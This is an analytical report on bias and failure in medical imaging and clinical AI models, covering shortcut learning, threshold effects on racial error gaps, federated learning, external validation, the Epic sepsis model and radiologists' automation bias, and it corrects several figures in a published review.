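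To prevent this, they compressed each image into a short list of features and trained two predictors on it, one for the disease and one for the source dataset. The compressing layers learn to minimise

E = L(disease) − λ L(source)

where each L is the size of a predictor's errors and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign means that the layers do better when the source predictor does worse. Meanwhile, the source predictor keeps trying to improve, so the layers have to remove whatever it relies on. λ started at 10 and fell towards 1 during training, so that removing the source came first.

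With ordinary training, one version of the model had an AUROC of 0.97 on COVIDx but only 0.55 on X-rays from Chinese hospitals, barely better than guessing. Lung masking and histogram equalization together raised the AUROC on the Chinese X-rays to 0.65. Disentanglement alone raised it to 0.68, and all three combined raised it to 0.71. The AUROC on COVIDx fell to 0.90 with disentanglement alone, but this may be no real loss, since some of the original 0.97 probably came from recognising the source of the images. Across all versions of the model, disentanglement improved results on the Chinese X-rays in five of six comparisons. The best AUROC on those X-rays was 0.73, so removing the shortcut didn't produce a good diagnostic model.

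Sutariya and Petersen tested whether preprocessing also weakens the racial signal. They compared lung masking, cropping to a rectangle around the lungs, and a form of histogram equalization that works on small tiles of the image. They trained their models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on Stanford's images.

| Preprocessing | AUROC for race, Stanford | AUROC for disease, Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
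| Lung masking | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Histogram equalization | 0.624 | 0.738 |

Masking removed the most racial information but also made diagnosis worse. Cropping looks like the best compromise, and Sutariya and Petersen call it effective. But its benefit was small and didn't appear on the Boston test images, where the AUROC for race was 0.639 without cropping and 0.641 with it. The average gap in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups narrowed from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford but widened from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston. Cropping is easy enough to be worth trying, but it doesn't remove the bias.

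Disentanglement is also limited because developers can only penalise a shortcut they already know about. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to find likely shortcuts in a dataset before training. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, from August 2026, gives an example. If a cancer clinic photographs skin lesions next to a ruler and a general clinic doesn't, a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer.

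*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method that gives every recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. In a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, the three top-ranked attributes were the year of collection and the image's original height and width, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of 0.86 to 0.89. All the images had been resized to the same dimensions, so the original height and width were probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly detectable (0.42) but had a utility of zero.

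Drenkow and colleagues estimate that a model relying fully on one of the top three could lose about 0.2 in AUROC in the worst case. They also suggest that G-AUDIT would have flagged the chest tubes that signaled a pneumothorax. It could have done so only if someone had recorded which X-rays showed a tube, because the tool can't test an attribute that isn't in the records.

### Check the threshold before retraining

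Sometimes a model ranks patients equally well in every group, and the gap in errors comes only from using the same decision threshold for everyone. The model itself then doesn't need fixing. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested how common this is. They combined nine publicly available image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, with simple classifiers for 13 chest X-ray findings, making 117 models. Each model had one threshold, set to give 80% sensitivity on validation images.

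| | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

Chance alone would produce a median difference of about four false positives per 100 in Boston and three at Stanford. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant race difference in AUROC. The racial mix differed between hospitals, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. This is a strong reason to test each hospital separately.

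A low false positive rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model works well for a group. Among patients under 40 in Boston, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13 out of 100 X-rays for Hispanic patients and 28 for White patients. But they found only 50 out of 100 true cases in the Hispanic group, compared with 70 in the White group. Across all ages in Boston, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance.

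Balancing the encoder's training data by race made little difference. The median gap was 9.6 false positives per 100 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group, 8.9 for those trained on the natural mix, and 9.3 for an untrained encoder with random weights. The encoder's training is therefore unlikely to be causing the gap. The remaining possible causes are the patients, the labels and the final classifier.

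A developer who finds a racial gap should therefore check the threshold first, since changing it takes minutes and retraining may not help. But the study doesn't show that the models rank all groups equally well. In Boston, the median difference in AUROC was 0.060. A real gap of that size would matter to patients, but a typical test could only detect differences above about 0.082. For age, the ranking differed significantly in 64 of the 117 models, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

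Lotfinia and colleagues did not test a remedy either. Setting a separate threshold for each race would require the hospital to know every patient's race when the model reads the scan, and to justify treating the same score differently depending on race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a less contentious approach by William Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

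### Too few patients, or none

Class imbalance occurs at several levels in imaging. A cluster of calcifications may cover less than 3% of a mammogram, most scans are normal, and some groups of patients are much smaller than others. Developers can discard examples from the larger class (downsampling), repeat examples from the smaller one (upsampling), or add slightly altered copies (augmentation). If a dataset has 9,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, downsampling to equal numbers discards the scans of 8,000 White patients. Upsampling shows the model each Black patient's scans nine times, so it may memorise those 1,000 people instead of learning what the disease looks like in others.

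Neither method can add data from patients who were never scanned. Suppose 1,000 people in a group have a heart condition, severe in 400 and mild in 600, and 300 of those with severe disease die before anyone can scan them. The dataset then contains 100 severe and 600 mild cases, so 14% are severe instead of 40%. Repeating every scan ten times leaves that share unchanged. The model's predictions become more confident but still reflect the wrong proportion, which is one way resampling may worsen bias, a risk the review describes. If developers knew the true proportion, they could repeat only the severe cases, but they would still be guessing that the survivors' scans resemble the scans the others would have had.

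The make-up of the training data matters in some tasks. Huti and colleagues trained models to identify a subtype of breast cancer from measurements of MRI scans. Models trained only on White patients were on average 9 percentage points more accurate for White patients, and those trained only on Black patients were 3.5 points more accurate for Black patients. For Black patients, average accuracy was about the same whether models were trained on 101 Black patients alone (61%) or on all 426 Black and White patients (60%). The cause remains uncertain because the test set had only 102 Black patients and the two groups also differed in age and tumour type.

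Balancing by race also leaves other imbalances, because every patient belongs to several groups at once. Lotfinia and colleagues used four categories for race, two for sex, four for age and three for insurance, which make 96 combinations. If 10,000 patients were spread evenly across these combinations, each would contain about 104 people, and a disease that affects 5% of patients would appear in about five of them.

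### Training across hospitals

Federated learning offers a way to reach more patients without moving their scans. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends only the model's weights, its internal numbers, to a central server. The server combines the copies and returns the result for another round. The standard method, FedAvg, takes an average weighted by the number of images:

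w = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + …

Here w₁ is the first hospital's set of weights, n₁ is its number of images and n is the total. If one hospital has 90,000 images and another has 10,000, their weights are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.1, so the combined model mostly reflects the larger hospital and its patients. An alternative called FedBN averages every layer except the batch normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network. Each hospital keeps its own version of these layers, so the model can adjust to local scanners and patients.

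*Evaluation of federated learning variations for COVID-19 diagnosis using chest radiographs*, a 2022 paper by Peng, Luo and colleagues including Gichoya, reported two experiments with data from 42 US and European hospitals. In one, hospital systems in Minnesota, Indiana and Georgia used FedAvg to train a shared model. It did better than a model trained in Minnesota alone when tested in Florida (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.67) and Spain (0.60 versus 0.56), though it still performed poorly in Spain. The difference in Minnesota (0.95 versus 0.94) was within chance.

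The other experiment simulated a federation of Minnesota, Florida and Spain, in which Minnesota supplied 87.9% of the training data. FedAvg did best in Minnesota and poorly at the two smaller sites, as expected from the formula. FedBN performed about as well as a model trained on all the data in one place. The methods performed similarly on the two systems left out of training, with AUROCs of 0.80 for FedAvg and 0.78 for FedBN in Indiana, and 0.70 for both at Emory in Georgia.

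The review recommends FedAvg for performance at outside hospitals and methods such as FedBN for local performance, but Peng and colleagues recommend either FedAvg or FedBN for outside hospitals. That makes FedBN the safer choice when one site is much larger than the others. Their results compare hospitals rather than racial or other subgroups within them, so they can't show whether federated training narrows gaps between those subgroups.

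Gichoya and colleagues point out that federated learning also makes bias harder to find because no one can examine all the images together. Each hospital could still calculate sensitivity and false positive rates for its own subgroups and share only the counts. Adding up the counts would give more reliable figures for small groups, provided the hospitals define the groups and label the disease the same way.

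## How should a model be tested, deployed and monitored?

### Testing on other hospitals' patients

Developers usually test a model on images held back from their own data. These come from the same scanners and kinds of patients as the training images, so a shortcut that worked in training will also work in the test. External validation, which uses data from institutions that did not supply the training data, gives a better estimate of how the model will perform elsewhere.

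Most models do worse on external data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. Performance fell for 81% of the algorithms. It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 49%, and by at least 0.10 for 24%. No study characteristic was associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital can't easily tell from a paper which models will maintain their performance. Gichoya and colleagues misreport the 49% figure, writing that nearly half the studies found a "modest increase", which wrongly suggests that models improve on external data about as often as they get worse.

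Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a smaller median drop in AUROC, about 0.03. But they included only six studies, and their table mislabels a model for nasopharynx scans as a prostate cancer detector. Their most useful case is a model that detects neck fractures. On older trauma patients, its sensitivity hardly changed (85% to 86%), but its false positive rate rose from 6% to 30%.

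External tests are often too small to compare subgroups. Gichoya and colleagues report a median size of 240 cases, about 47% of them positive, or roughly 113 patients with the disease. If a tenth of those patients belong to a minority group, the test includes only about 11 patients with the disease from that group, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

So many positive cases also make a model's alerts look more reliable than they will be in a clinic. If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, 88% of its alerts in such a test would be correct, compared with 14% in a clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease.

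A model can also fail without anyone noticing. Many classifiers end by converting an internal number z into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Every value of z produces a score between 0 and 1, and no score is reserved for unfamiliar images. If an X-ray of a knee gives z = 3, a pneumothorax model will return 0.95, the same score it might give a collapsed lung. Gichoya and colleagues call this failing "silently". They describe it confusingly, first as giving no output and then as guessing without stating any uncertainty. The guess is more dangerous, because staff can notice a missing result.

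A hospital can screen out images of knees, but a child's chest or an image from a new scanner is harder to catch. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) advise using a model on children with great caution, "if at all", when its makers tested it only on adults.

### What regulatory clearance shows

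Gichoya and colleagues cite a count of 151 imaging AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by November 2021. Only 64% were validated on clinical data, and 34% were validated at several institutions that were named. Scanner details were given for 5% and patient demographics for 4%. These figures are five years old, and a missing breakdown doesn't prove that the company never compared groups. But Walston and colleagues' 2026 count of published validation studies suggests that buyers still rarely get this information.

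The figures support the review's conclusion that clearance does not guarantee fairness, but not its statement that most of these products show bias in use, because the figures count what companies reported and don't measure how the products perform.

Gichoya and colleagues also argue that companies have no incentive to deal with bias in their first application, because they must resubmit a model whenever they update it. But if changes are expensive after clearance, one would expect a company to have more reason to get the model right beforehand. The rule is more likely to discourage companies from fixing products already on sale.

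Brady and colleagues describe draft FDA guidance that would ease this problem by letting a company submit a plan for future changes with its application. In January 2024 the guidance had not taken effect, and it would have covered new applications rather than products already cleared.

The review criticizes regulators in the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union for telling developers to consider bias without specifying how, or what happens if they don't. The EU has since adopted its AI Act. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the Act calls for users to understand how reliable a tool is and how it may be biased, especially in areas such as health. This doesn't establish how large a gap between groups is acceptable. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) describes US federal requirements as being narrowed, and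 offers hospital leaders a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses.

Commercial secrecy makes outside checks harder. Gichoya and colleagues call a proprietary model a "black box inside a black box", because researchers can't see how it works and can't get the private data the company tested it on. They suggest secure research environments in which evaluators can test a model while part of the data or code stays hidden. A hospital that already runs the product can test it more simply, using only the model's scores and its patients' outcomes.

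### The Epic sepsis model

The University of Michigan's hospital did this with a tool for sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs and needs rapid treatment. The tool came from Epic Systems, whose records software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used at the time. Epic had released the tool in 2018. It gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports the results of the 2021 study, which covered nearly 40,000 hospitalisations. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. The model flagged almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%.

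Much of the difference came from how Epic labelled sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Antibiotic orders were also among its inputs, so a doctor who ordered the drug could raise the score. An alert after that order gives the doctor no new information, but it counts as a success if the evaluator dates sepsis from a later event. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A later Michigan study used only data from before any treatment or medical test. On those data the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

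The review also misstates one of the study's best-known figures. Gichoya and colleagues write that the model identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed. The 7% is 183 of all 2,552 patients with sepsis. These 183 were patients whom the model flagged and who did not get timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the patients the model missed did get them in time, which is enough to reconstruct the whole picture:

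| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 660 | 183 |
| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 684 |

Clinicians failed to treat about 867 patients in time, and the model flagged 183 of them, or 21%. That is three times the review's figure, but still poor for a tool meant to catch what doctors miss.

The false alarms also burdened staff. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to assess eight people to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every high score, they would have had to make 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. People who get so many false alarms start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. Gichoya and colleagues report that where remote clinicians monitored the alerts, the constant interruptions led nurses on the ward to cover the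 video camera.

Epic disputed the findings. It cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the tool with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, and it objected that Michigan had set a low alert threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Results also varied across external tests of this first version, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

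Epic released a second version of the model in 2022 but didn't withdraw the first, although Gichoya and colleagues write that the model's failure led to its "withdrawal". In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to Epic figures reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the systems, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold at each site that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

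| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scale 0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. Its AUROCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. This suggests it relies much less on doctors' suspicions.

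No single threshold would suit all four systems. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Nor does the best AUROC guarantee the most reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the lowest false positive rate, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon. The reason is prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

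share of alerts correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Among the patients in the analysis, 6.4% in Oregon had sepsis and only 1.8% at MetroHealth.

The 60% sensitivity is also somewhat inflated. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. This removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, where sensitivity falls to about 42% if those cases count as missed. Their definition of sepsis also requires a culture and antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose sepsis nobody suspected and treated. If doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in some groups, the test will leave out many of the cases they miss in those groups.

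Wong and colleagues compared groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found none for which the model did markedly better or worse than expected from the group's sepsis rate. But they compared AUROCs, scores and sepsis rates, not sensitivity or false positive rates at the alert threshold. A shared threshold can produce unequal errors even when AUROCs match, so the audit can't show whether the alerts miss more patients in one group than in another.

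### When doctors follow wrong advice

Radiology models mostly advise a doctor, who can in principle overrule them. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), which the review cites, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues tested how well this works. They asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two types of liver cancer on 80 slides. Each read every slide twice, once with a model's help and once without, at least two weeks apart.

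Overall accuracy was 89.8% without the model's help and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But correct advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 4.289, and wrong advice multiplied them by 0.253. A pathologist with a 90% chance of being right alone would have about a 97% chance with correct advice and a 69% chance with wrong advice. The model was right in 84% of the readings, so the many small gains and the fewer, larger losses nearly cancelled out.

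Gichoya and colleagues report that correct advice did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Kiani and colleagues, who found that it did. They also cite the experiment as evidence that the type of explanation affects how much a model biases its user. The experiment can't show that, because every assisted reading came with the same display, which gave a probability for each cancer and a heatmap.

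The claim about explanations may still be right. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a study in which doctors seemed to rely too much on AI when it pointed to a specific area of an X-ray. But explanations don't have a consistent effect. Of the 13 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that measured performance with explained advice, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

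Recent evidence from mammography suggests that automation bias can be severe. In a 2026 experiment, radiologists' median sensitivity was 71% without AI but 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers. The test used 60 mammograms, with 14 false negatives and 14 false positives (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). A clinic would soon stop using a tool that was wrong this often, so the experiment measures the harm from a wrong suggestion, not how often wrong suggestions occur in practice.

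This kind of deference can widen a gap between groups. If two groups have 100 cancers each, a model might miss 10 in one and 30 in the other. Radiologists reading alone, with 71% sensitivity, would overlook about 3 of those 10 and 9 of those 30. If deferring to the model lowered their sensitivity to 39%, they would overlook about 6 and 18, doubling the gap from 6 cancers to 12. This calculation leaves out any cancers that the model's correct suggestions help radiologists find.

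Doctors don't always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which a second reader checks the first, and found that the odds of correcting a mistaken first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person) because the model raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

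Testing should also check how doctors manage the patient, not only whether they read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees saw misleading AI estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to match the AI.

### A sequence for one hospital

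The review's advice on deployment is scattered and leaves out two steps a hospital needs. Brady and colleagues cover most of what is missing.

| Step | Gichoya and colleagues (2023) | Brady and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Test on local data | Yes | Yes; at a minimum, compare local patients and scanners with those in the company's test |
| Compare subgroups | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Set the threshold locally | Only as "fine tuning and calibration" | Yes, and again if an update requires it |
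| Train staff | No, though they warn of automation bias | Yes, including new arrivals |
| Monitor | Yes, with no schedule | At least yearly, and after relevant software or equipment changes |
| Decide when to switch off | No | A plan for reporting failures and for working while staff investigate |

A hospital can do the local test on past scans before any doctor sees the model's output. The main difficulty is finding enough sick patients in each group. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points either way, it needs

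n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

patients with the disease per group. If 2% of patients have it, a random sample would need about 3,100 scans from each group. It is cheaper to search the records for confirmed cases, and to use a smaller random sample to measure false positives. Small hospitals may have to pool their counts with others.

The hospital should choose the threshold on one part of this test set and check it on the rest, or the results will look better than they are. It can then write down, for each group, how many missed cases and false alarms the threshold will produce per 1,000 scans. Radiologists and managers can debate those numbers more easily than an AUROC.

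Brady and colleagues also recommend using the local test for training, by sorting the model's errors into types and showing them to radiologists before launch. Such warnings may help. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, telling people about an AI's mistakes reduced its influence on their decisions, though the diseases and tissue samples were fictitious. Training alone is unlikely to be enough. In an earlier mammography experiment summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

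After launch, the hospital should repeat the test whenever the model's software, the scanners or the imaging protocol changes. Brady and colleagues cite an update to a breast-screening product that changed the share of women recalled for more tests so much that the threshold had to be changed too. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks would reveal such a shift. Between tests, staff can track how many scans the model flags each month. If it normally flags 100 of 2,000, a month with 130 is very unlikely to be chance. But a group that makes up 5% of patients would have only about five flagged scans a month, and that number could double by chance, so the hospital has to add up results for small groups over a year or more.

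Brady and colleagues also suggest comparing the model's output with radiologists' final reports. This takes little effort, but automation bias undermines it, because a radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion will produce a report that agrees with the model. Some comparisons should therefore use reports by radiologists who haven't seen the output, or later evidence such as biopsies.

The rule for switching off a model should include a numerical threshold, a deadline and a person with the authority to act. For example, a hospital might suspend a model if sensitivity in any group falls more than 10 points below its level in the local test, unless the head of radiology can explain the drop within two weeks. These figures are only illustrative, and a stroke triage tool would need stricter ones. Before launch, the hospital should set its own figures and decide how staff will work without the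 model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, with no alerts reaching clinicians, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.
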